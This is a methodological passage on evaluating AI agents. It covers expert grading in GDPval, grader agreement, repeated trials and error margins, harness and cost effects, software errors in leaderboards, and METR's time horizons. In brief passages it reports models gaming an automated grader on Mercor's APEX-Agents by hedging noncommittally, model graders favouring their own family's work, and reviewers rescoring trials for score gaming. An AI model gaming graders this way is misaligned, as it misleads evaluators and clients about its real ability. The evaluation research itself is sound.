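For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare agents' work with that of other professionals. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal memo or a sales forecast, come from 44 occupations. Experienced practitioners based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. For a public subset of 220 tasks, graders from the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled products, using the original request and reference files.

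The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. These clues could have let a grader's views about AI affect the grades. The maintainers in METR's study might also have recognised human patches that their project had already merged.

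Reviewing a work product for the first time took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Doing the task took 404 minutes. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At 109 minutes each, these would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The actual cost was presumably lower, because graders could rank several products together and would get faster on a task they had seen before. But the wage figure probably understates what senior professionals charge.

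The best model in the original results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. That figure is now over a year old. The breakdown of the losses is still instructive, because it shows how much the form of the question matters. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a second group of experts a sample of GPT-5's products that had lost to the human version:

| Second verdict on GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
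|---|---|
| Better than the human version after all | 23% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human version | about 48% |
| Bad or catastrophic | about 29%, including 3% catastrophic |

About 70% of the ratings therefore described usable work. A client who had only GPT-5's version might well have accepted it, so losing a blind comparison is not the same as failing the task. The model's version can also win simply because the human version was poor.

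Appearance affected these comparisons. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, including black squares that appeared in more than half of its PDF files. Prompting it to render its files as images and inspect them removed the squares and, together with other instructions, raised its win rate by about five points. Penalizing poor formatting is not necessarily bias, since professionals do care whether a report is presentable. But part of a model's measured deficit in legal or financial work came from problems with fonts and page layout.

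### When graders disagree

Patwardhan and colleagues counted a win for the model's product as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. They defined the agreement between two grades as one minus the difference between them, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Agreement was 70.8% between pairs of experts and 65.7% between the experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5.

A difference of five points sounds small, but it hides a larger difference in accuracy. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that graders make their mistakes independently. Two experts who are each right with probability $a$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

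$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.708 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.82$$

An automated grader that is right with probability $b$ agrees with such an expert at the rate

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = 0.657 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \approx 0.74$$

Under these assumptions, a single expert is right 82% of the time and the automated grader 74%. A majority vote of three experts would be right 92% of the time. Going from one expert to three therefore improves accuracy more (10 percentage points) than going from the automated grader to one expert (8 points).

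As with model graders, a high agreement rate means little when most of the work is bad. GPT-4o's win rate in GDPval was 12.5%, and two graders who each picked its work at random that often, independently of each other, would agree 78% of the time. Agreement in GDPval was highest for the least capable models, and it falls as agents approach professional quality, when evaluators need it most.

Adding graders averages out random disagreement, but some graders disagree because they have different priorities. In GDPval, Claude did best on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a panel that cares most about layout would rank the two differently from one that cares most about accuracy. Averaging the scores of a hundred graders with the same priorities would only measure their shared preference more precisely. Evaluators comparing agents should at least use the same graders for every agent and report how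 much the ranking changes from one grader to another.

Non-expert human graders cost less than experts but can be less accurate than a model. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had three administrative assistants grade 47 school essays each, which took about five hours. Their marks differed from experts' marks by an average of 15.9% of the scale. GPT-4.1, with the same rubric, was about three percentage points closer to the experts. On 48 answers about biology, it was 1.5 points closer than three research assistants, a difference that could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues estimate that the model used less than a thousandth as much time and money. The pilot was very small and tested grading of text rather than agent work, but it gives little reason to hire untrained graders for a task that needs expertise.

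### What each kind of grader is good for

The measurements come from different benchmarks, so the table gives orders of magnitude rather than a controlled comparison.

| | Code | Language model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very little per trial, after the work of writing the checks | Under a thousandth of the cost of non-experts in the RAND pilot | About $86 per expert review in GDPval |
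| Speed | Usually seconds or minutes | 2 hours for the agent grader that Zhuge and colleagues tested | 86.5 hours for the experts in the same test; 109 minutes per review in GDPval |
| Repeatability | Same verdict every time, unless a test is unstable | Swapping two answers changed 2.6% of Opus 5.5's verdicts and 29.3% of Haiku 5.5's | Experts agreed 71% of the time in GDPval; maintainers accepted 68% of patches already merged |
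| Coverage of quality | Only what someone thought to check | Anything in the rubric that the grader can open and read | The whole product, including faults that nobody listed |
| Typical bias | Against unexpected formats and routes | Towards confident claims, and possibly its own family's work | Towards polish, and for or against work that looks like AI |

GDPval's automated grader could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, because they required internet access, involved programs in languages other than Python, or included sounds other than speech. It also agreed less with the experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own output, and Hong found that models preferred their own work to better human work on Epoch's tasks. Both findings strengthen the case for using a grader from a different model family, although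 people also find it harder to agree on strong work.

Another problem with automated graders is that agents can adapt to them. Mercor (2026), a company that builds benchmarks of professional work, found in July that models were raising their scores on its APEX-Agents benchmark by hedging heavily instead of committing to an answer, which would not satisfy a client who had paid for a recommendation. Mercor changed the benchmark so that noncommittal answers no longer earn credit.

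The strongest argument for human grading is that many benchmarks claim to measure professional work, which is close to claiming to measure whether professionals would accept the work. Automated scores can miss differences that matter to professionals. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were level on SWE-bench's tests but differed in code quality. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were level on Epoch's index but differed by 17 points in Epoch's office.

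Automated grading is more practical than human review when evaluators need many comparisons. A developer who tests a new version of an agent every day can't wait for 3,600 hours of reviews. Automated errors also tend to cancel when a developer compares two similar versions, because a test that wrongly rejects one version's solution will probably reject the other's. Other people can rerun the tests a year later and get the same verdicts, whereas a maintainer's standards may have changed by then. METR expects maintainers' standards to change in open-source projects as agents write and review more of the code.

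An automated score is therefore usually adequate for deciding whether version B is better than version A, provided nobody has tuned B to the grader. It is a poor basis for claims about absolute performance, such as "this agent resolves 58% of issues", because the maintainers in METR's study would have merged far fewer. Such claims need at least a sample of human verdicts.

### Combining them

Most serious evaluations now use more than one kind of grader. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from grading its agent by hand to using model graders. The product team writes the criteria, and people periodically check the model's grades. METR's study ran tests first, and maintainers spent almost all their time on patches that had passed. FrontierCode uses code to check whatever it can and a model to judge the rest.

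In a fuller version of this design, code first rejects work that fails an essential condition, for example because a file is missing or a test fails. Two language models from different companies then grade the rest. People settle the cases where the models disagree, and they also grade a random sample of the cases where the models agree and of the work that code rejected. They should grade before seeing any automated verdict, as the engineers did in the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, because a plausible explanation from a model can sway them.

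An invented evaluation with 1,000 trials shows how the numbers fit together:

| Group | Trials | People review | What they find | Estimated good trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by code | 400 | 30 at random | 1 is good | 13 |
| Models disagree | 90 | All 90 | 40 are good | 40 |
| Models agree (360 passes, 150 fails) | 510 | 60 at random | The models passed 3 too many | 334 |

In the last row, 3 surplus passes in 60 trials is 5%, or about 26 of the 510 trials. Subtracting 26 from 360 leaves 334. The estimated success rate is $(13 + 40 + 334)/1000$, or about 39%. Scoring by code alone would have given 60%. People reviewed 180 trials instead of 1,000, which takes about 330 hours instead of 1,800 at GDPval's 109 minutes per review.

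The evaluator has to tally disputed and undisputed trials separately. The models disagree mostly on difficult cases, so the error rate there can't be applied to the cases on which they agree. Sending people only the disputed trials would also miss any mistake that both models make, such as accepting an agent's confident summary. Dong and colleagues included 30 undisputed trials in their human review of computer-use benchmarks, which allowed them to look for such errors.

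Evaluators can easily leave out the small sample of rejected work, but here one good trial among 30 adds more than a percentage point to the result. A second good trial would have raised the estimate by another 1.3 points. When code rejects a large share of the trials, the evaluator should review more of the rejected ones or fix the checks.

A model grader's accuracy also depends on how it is given the rubric. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of prompting a grader, and the simplest, with the whole rubric in one prompt, was generally the most accurate. Splitting the rubric into a hierarchy of criteria made the grades worse, contrary to Anthropic's advice to grade each dimension separately. However, the study used older models, and only one of its four datasets contained agent work, with six tasks. Evaluators can find out which method works better for their own benchmark by trying both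 on trials that people have already graded.

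## Repeated trials, budgets and statistical error

An agent's score would vary from run to run even with a perfect grader, because an agent rarely does a task the same way twice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two agent harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 trials. In each set of ten runs with the same setup, the highest score was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the lowest. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points and are based on a single run.

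### How identical trials diverge

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, two runs can differ. Small rounding errors in the server's arithmetic vary from run to run, partly because the server processes requests in batches, and these errors can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first.

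A small difference in wording between two runs can lead to different strategies, because each action changes what the agent reads next. In one Django task, the agent has to let programmers loop over a paginator's pages directly. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file, later inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

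Temperature 0 delays this divergence but doesn't prevent it. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56, but scores varied as much as before. The setting also cut the agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already advised against lowering the temperature just to make scores vary less.

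Results can vary more between runs when tasks are long. On an expense task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of workflows in business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both scored 0.80 in their best run, but the Qwen model did not repeat that score.

### At least one success, or all successes

Suppose an agent makes $n$ trials at a task and $c$ of them succeed. If an evaluator picks $k$ of those trials at random, the chance that at least one is a success and the chance that all are successes are

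$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 trials, its observed success rate is 60%. With $k = 3$, there are 120 ways to choose three of those trials. Four of these combinations contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 96.7% and pass^3 is 16.7%.

The simpler method of raising the observed rate to a power gives 93.6% for pass@k and 21.6% for pass^k. Because the 60% is an estimate from ten trials, this method understates pass@k and overstates pass^k on average. The counting formulas are correct on average.

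Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users expect the same result every time. A programmer who can test five proposed patches needs only one that works. Pass@k suits work that is easy to check, because the user has to recognise which attempt succeeded. An airline customer with a wrong booking can't discard it and try again, so Yao and colleagues scored τ-bench with pass^k.

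A benchmark's pass^3 is the chance that an agent passes a task in all three trials, averaged over the tasks. It can't be calculated from the overall pass rate alone. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each task has a pass^3 of 42%. An agent that always passes half the tasks and has a 50% chance of passing each of the others also has an overall pass rate of 75%, but its pass^3 is 56%.

Real agents are closer to the uneven case. On ShellBench, Koc and colleagues' benchmark of everyday tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single trials. It passed at least one of three trials on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been 94.7% and 24.4%.

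### Margins of error

Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from all the tasks of that kind that someone might have written. If an agent attempts each of $N$ independent tasks once and passes a share $s$, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}} \qquad\qquad s \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

At a pass rate of 50%, the margin is ±13.9 points with 50 tasks and ±4.4 points with 500. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. For partial scores such as those on OSWorld 2.0, the standard deviation of the task scores replaces $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. These margins account only for chance, so grader error needs a separate correction.

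Running each task $K$ times helps, but only up to a point, because the error has two parts:

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{trials}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{tasks}}$ measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task, and $V_{\text{trials}}$ is the average chance variation between trials of the same task. Extra trials shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes $V_{\text{tasks}}$ 1/12 and $V_{\text{trials}}$ 1/6. The margins are then:

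| Design | Total trials | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one trial each | 50 | ±13.9 points |
| 50 tasks, four trials each | 200 | ±9.8 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited trials | – | ±8.0 points |
| 200 tasks, one trial each | 200 | ±6.9 points |

Repeating trials on 50 tasks, however many times, cannot reduce the margin of error to that of a single trial on each of 200 tasks. A common mistake is to treat four trials on each of 50 tasks as 200 independent results, which gives a margin of ±6.9 points when the real margin is ±9.8.

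Extra trials may reduce the error even less for real agents. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, three trials give a mixed result with probability $3p(1-p)$, so dividing the share of mixed results by three estimates $V_{\text{trials}}$. For GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, 26.3% of cases were mixed, which makes $V_{\text{trials}}$ about 0.088 out of a total of 0.234. Differences between tasks account for the remaining 63% of the total. For any one harness and effort setting, the margin would therefore stay at or above about ±7.5 points however many more trials were run on ShellBench's 100 tasks.

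Variation between tasks matters when the score stands for a general skill, which is nearly always the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point. It does not matter for a regression suite, where only these particular tasks count. The number of runs each version then needs, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, is about

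$$15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores between runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data its median was 1.5 points. At that level, a 5-point difference takes two runs of each version, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

Related tasks widen the margin of error because their results partly repeat the same information. An agent that understands Django will tend to pass many of the Django tasks that make up nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. If tasks come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For 500 tasks in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows from ±4.4 to ±7.3 points, the same as for about 180 independent tasks. Miller found that the standard error grew by a factor of just over 3 on DROP,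 a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

### Comparing agents task by task

Two agents that attempt the same tasks share the luck of which tasks the designers chose. A paired comparison removes much of that luck by looking at the difference on each task. In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, agent A passes 60 and agent B passes 50:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 45 | 15 |
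| **A fails** | 5 | 35 |

Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a margin of ±13.7 points on A's 10-point lead, so the lead could easily be chance. The paired calculation uses the share of tasks on which the agents disagree, $d = 0.20$, and the difference between their scores, $\Delta = 0.10$:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.01}{100}} \approx 0.044$$

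The margin falls to ±8.5 points, and the interval no longer includes zero. This requires only publishing results for each task, which readers need to do the calculation themselves.

A leaderboard involves many comparisons. Twenty equally good agents form 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten "significant" differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) concludes that ranking claims need both task-level pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

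### Harness, effort and hardware

Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and agent harness, because the harness can change the result. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed what one harness does when the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once, fills up. The new version shortened old tool results and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the same model and a very small window, the agent completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43.

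With ordinary settings, the choice of harness matters less consistently. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses, using reruns as the baseline. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning an agent changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

For some models, scores did differ between harnesses. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it does not resume a response that hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led one of them by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. A single run can also be misleading. On a larger set of 445 tasks, one run showed a significant 3.4-point gap between two harnesses, but the average gap over two runs was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

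ShellBench has the broadest comparison. Koc and colleagues' November 2026 preprint covered 53,100 trials by 12 models, and the December version covered 84,600 trials by 19 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort. Among the 18 models that ran in every harness, the best and worst models in a given harness differed by a median of 47.9 points. The best and worst harnesses for a given model differed by a median of 8.3 points, well above the 2 or 3 points that variation between trials would produce.

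No harness stood out overall, with averages ranging only from 42.2% to 44.7%. The differences again depended on which model was paired with which harness. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the harness Pi but lost to it by 7.6 in Claude Code. Among the five best models, the choice of harness made slightly more difference (9.6 points) than the choice of model (7.9), although picking the top five by score makes the models look more similar.

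The effort setting can also change how models rank. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked fifth at the lowest effort setting, with 50.5%, and first at the highest, with 66.4%. Eighteen of the 19 models scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), an earlier paper by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), reports 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. By contrast, more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy there in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is weak evidence that effort does harm, because 21 of 36 is close to what chance would produce if effort made no difference, and some of the benchmarks are as small as τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The models were also older. Still, HAL shows that evaluators can't assume the highest effort setting gives an agent's best score.

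The agent's computing resources are also part of its budget. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of memory and processing power. Under strict limits, the system stopped any trial that exceeded its allowance even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut these errors to 2.1% with no clear effect on the score, since most of the stopped trials would have failed anyway. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 points over the strict setting, because agents could install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory.

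Brute force therefore works better under generous limits than under strict ones, which reward economical solutions. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match. Terminal-Bench used the same method to set resources for version 4.0, which gives agents eight hours per task so that frontier models rarely run out of time.

### Accuracy against cost

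A ranking by accuracy alone can change when cost is also considered. The table lists the seven models with the highest ShellBench scores, averaged over harnesses and effort settings. Koc and colleagues estimated the costs from token counts and listed prices. Gemini's cost omits one harness. The last column shows cost divided by pass rate.

| Model | Pass rate | Cost per trial | Cost per success |
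|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 | $1.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | $0.83 | $1.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 | $0.31 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | $0.56 | $0.95 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | $0.46 | $0.78 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.7% | $0.18 | $0.33 |
| Hy4 | 49.3% | $0.085 | $0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol ranks third on accuracy but costs about a sixth as much as the leader. Switching from Sol to GPT-6 Astra adds $0.91 per trial and yields 1.1 more successes per hundred trials, so the switch is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than about $83. The 1.1-point difference may also be due to chance.

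The *Pareto frontier* is the set of agents that no other agent beats on cost or pass rate without being worse on the other. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are not on it, because GPT-6.1 Sol passes more tasks for less money. Kapoor and colleagues apply a stricter rule, which also compares each agent with random mixtures of agents. Sending 90% of tasks to GPT-6.1 Sol and 10% to Hy4 would cost $0.18 per trial and pass about 60% of tasks, so GPT-6.2 Sol is excluded too. On HAL, the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, was on the frontier for only one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven of nine.

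The harness affects cost more than it affects accuracy. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of trials at $0.60 per trial in the Pi harness, and 62.4% at $1.94 per trial in the OpenClaw harness. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

### Silent errors in evaluation software

All these calculations assume that the evaluation harness recorded the trials correctly. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked the published files of HAL and the τ²-bench leaderboard, without running any agent, and found errors that had produced believable numbers.

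HAL ran τ-bench's airline tasks with an agent harness written for the benchmark and with its own general-purpose one. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower. This gap is weak evidence that generality reduces accuracy, because only 51% of that harness's trials were graded, compared with 98% for the other. τ-bench grades a trial only if it ends in a recognised way, for example when the simulated customer signs off. The general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and stopped, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded the trial as a failure.

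Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to every trial. The general-purpose harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap between the two harnesses disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, where τ-bench passes even an agent that does nothing, a known weakness that had already helped the other harness. On tasks that do require a change, the score rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 recovered successes on those tasks included the required change, so this part of the gain reflects solved tasks.

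HAL's reported costs were also wrong. Its logging software recorded some model calls twice, once for the outer piece of software and once for the inner one, and HAL counted both. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Because the error varied between runs, it could move agents on or off the cost frontier, so HAL's frontiers should be read with caution. Some cost gaps are too large for double counting to explain. On one web benchmark, two agents whose accuracy differed by two percentage points cost $171 and $1,577. Even if only the larger figure were halved, that agent would still cost more than four times as much as the other.

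The third error at HAL affects anyone who studies its transcripts. τ-bench's grader runs the reference actions to find the correct final database, and HAL saved these actions in the agent's own list of actions. They appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records, including 58 that show the complete correct sequence even though the agent called no tools.

On τ²-bench, the errors came from regrading saved trials with newer software. An announced correction to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Changes to the criteria for 14 airline tasks moved older scores by −7 to +2.5 points. In telecom, the new software misread four files and rebuilt their environments without the customer's tools. It still printed results for these files, but their scores were 59 to 82 points lower.

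Liu proposes a check for each kind of error:

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Ungraded trials stored as failures | Report the share of trials that reached the grader |
| Model calls counted twice | Add up only the outermost calls, and print the ratio of all recorded usage to that total |
| Grader's actions in the transcript | Label every action with who produced it |
| Regrading that changes scores | Name the grader's version, publish scores before and after, and stop if too many replayed actions fail to match |
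| Corrections that users never see | Put a list of known errors inside the downloadable data |

HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors within five weeks and added warnings to the website. As of early November 2026, they had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived records.

Fixing faults in a benchmark can change agents' scores and sometimes their ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re fixed faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), correcting a faulty grader lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed the ranking at the top.

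Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show which old results remain usable. A change in the first number means evaluators must run the agents again, because the tasks or resources have changed. A change in the second means they can keep the old trials but must regrade them, and a change in the third means the old scores remain valid.

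## Scores expressed in human time, money and rank

Two agents that each score 60% on different benchmarks may be far from equally capable, because the tasks on one benchmark may be much harder. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did far better on the first OSWorld than on OSWorld 2.0.

The percentages may also count different things. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) ran three agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, kept each benchmark's own grader, and listed what each grader reports. The table shows what 60% would mean on some of these benchmarks.

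| Benchmark | What a score of 60% means | GPT-6 Astra's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Every final-state test passes on 60% of tasks | 61.1% |
| ProgramBench | On average, 60% of a task's hidden tests pass | 74.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | The agent earns 60% of the checkpoint points | 73.7% |
| PPTArena | A model grader's two ratings out of 5 add up to 6 | 64.0% |
| Cowthello, a game task from METR | The agent wins 42% of games against its hardest opponent | 60.0%, averaged with one other METR task |
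| PostTrainBench | A small model that the agent trained gets 60% on a coding or maths test | 75.9% |
| ALE-Bench | No percentage: each problem has its own units | 3,067 on a contest performance scale |
| YC-Bench | No percentage: the result is a simulated company's final funds | $670,000 |

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also average the 16 benchmarks that do give percentages, with equal weights. GPT-6 Astra gets 61.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 55.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 54.6%. Such an average depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 76 points on PostTrainBench, which supplied only two tasks, and that gap alone adds almost five points to Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in the average.

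Anchoring a score means converting it into a quantity that exists outside the benchmark, such as the time a professional needs, the price a client pays, or a rank among human contestants. RE-Bench's scale, which sets an expert's result at 1, is a simple example. Anchoring should make scores easier to interpret. It should also make scores from different benchmarks comparable, provided the outside quantity tracks how hard the tasks are for an agent.

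### METR's time horizon, step by step

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
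2. The agent attempts each task six times, and code scores each trial as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious trials for score gaming and rescore them if necessary.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

If $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes, the curve is

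$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the agent's overall ability and $\beta$ how quickly its odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. Solving for the length $h_q$ at which the agent succeeds with probability $q$ gives

$$\log_2 h_q = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

An invented suite has five tasks:

| Human time | Successes in six trials | Fitted chance of success |
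|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 | 98% |
| 8 minutes | 5 | 87% |
| 32 minutes | 3 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 1 | 13% |
| 512 minutes | 0 | 2% |

The best-fitting curve has $\alpha = 4.84$ and $\beta = 0.97$. At $q = 0.5$ the logarithm on the right is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{4.84/0.97}$, or about 32 minutes. At $q = 0.8$ the logarithm is 1.39, and the horizon falls to about 12 minutes.

METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

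A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take people, not how long the agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Even at an agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

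### Estimates, and agents that outgrow the tasks

METR's public estimates through May 2026 use a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the suite in January and supplies all but the last row of this table. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

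| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

For most of these models, the top of the interval is three to five times the bottom. For Opus 4.6 it is more than 12 times, because the suite has few tasks that Opus 4.6 fails.

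Suppose a later agent passes every trial on the first four tasks in the invented suite and five of six on the longest. If the slope is unconstrained, the best-fitting curve drops vertically at 512 minutes, giving a horizon of about 8.5 hours. If the slope has to match the earlier agent's, the curve falls gradually and the horizon is about 31 hours. Both curves fit the 30 trials well, and only results on longer tasks could show which is right.

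*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a real example from a different suite, which tests the model without written reasoning. The model had passed nearly everything on ten of the shorter benchmarks. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model failed them all, cut its estimated time horizon from 150 minutes to about 19 minutes.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It published its next update on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

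Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no interval for either figure and notes that most of the new human times are estimates.

### Objections and METR's replies

Of the objections, METR most readily concedes that there are too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. A few results can therefore change a strong model's horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer could raise its model's horizon by getting the longest tasks right through luck or overfitting.

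METR replies that it is adding long tasks, and that the January suite already had more than twice as many as the previous one. The added tasks lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The November suite goes further, but it relies mostly on guessed human times. That seems reasonable while nobody can afford to hire enough experts for week-long tasks, though it weakens the link to human work that the horizon depends on.

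A second complaint is that the tasks are too tidy, since they are self-contained, have clear success criteria and involve no colleagues. METR agrees, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a day's work in any given job.

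In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) gives METR-based estimates of the time horizon at an 80% success rate that are 33 times the horizon OpenAI found on its own internal work and 41 times Google's figure. I am more confident that the METR-based estimates are higher than I am in the size of the difference.

For the METR side of the comparison, Naam converted scores from Epoch AI's index into hours rather than using METR's own measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a quarter of a company's tasks are impossible for reasons outside the agent's control, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length. Even so, according to Faisal, OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite.

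METR responded to this objection in its November update with tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful.

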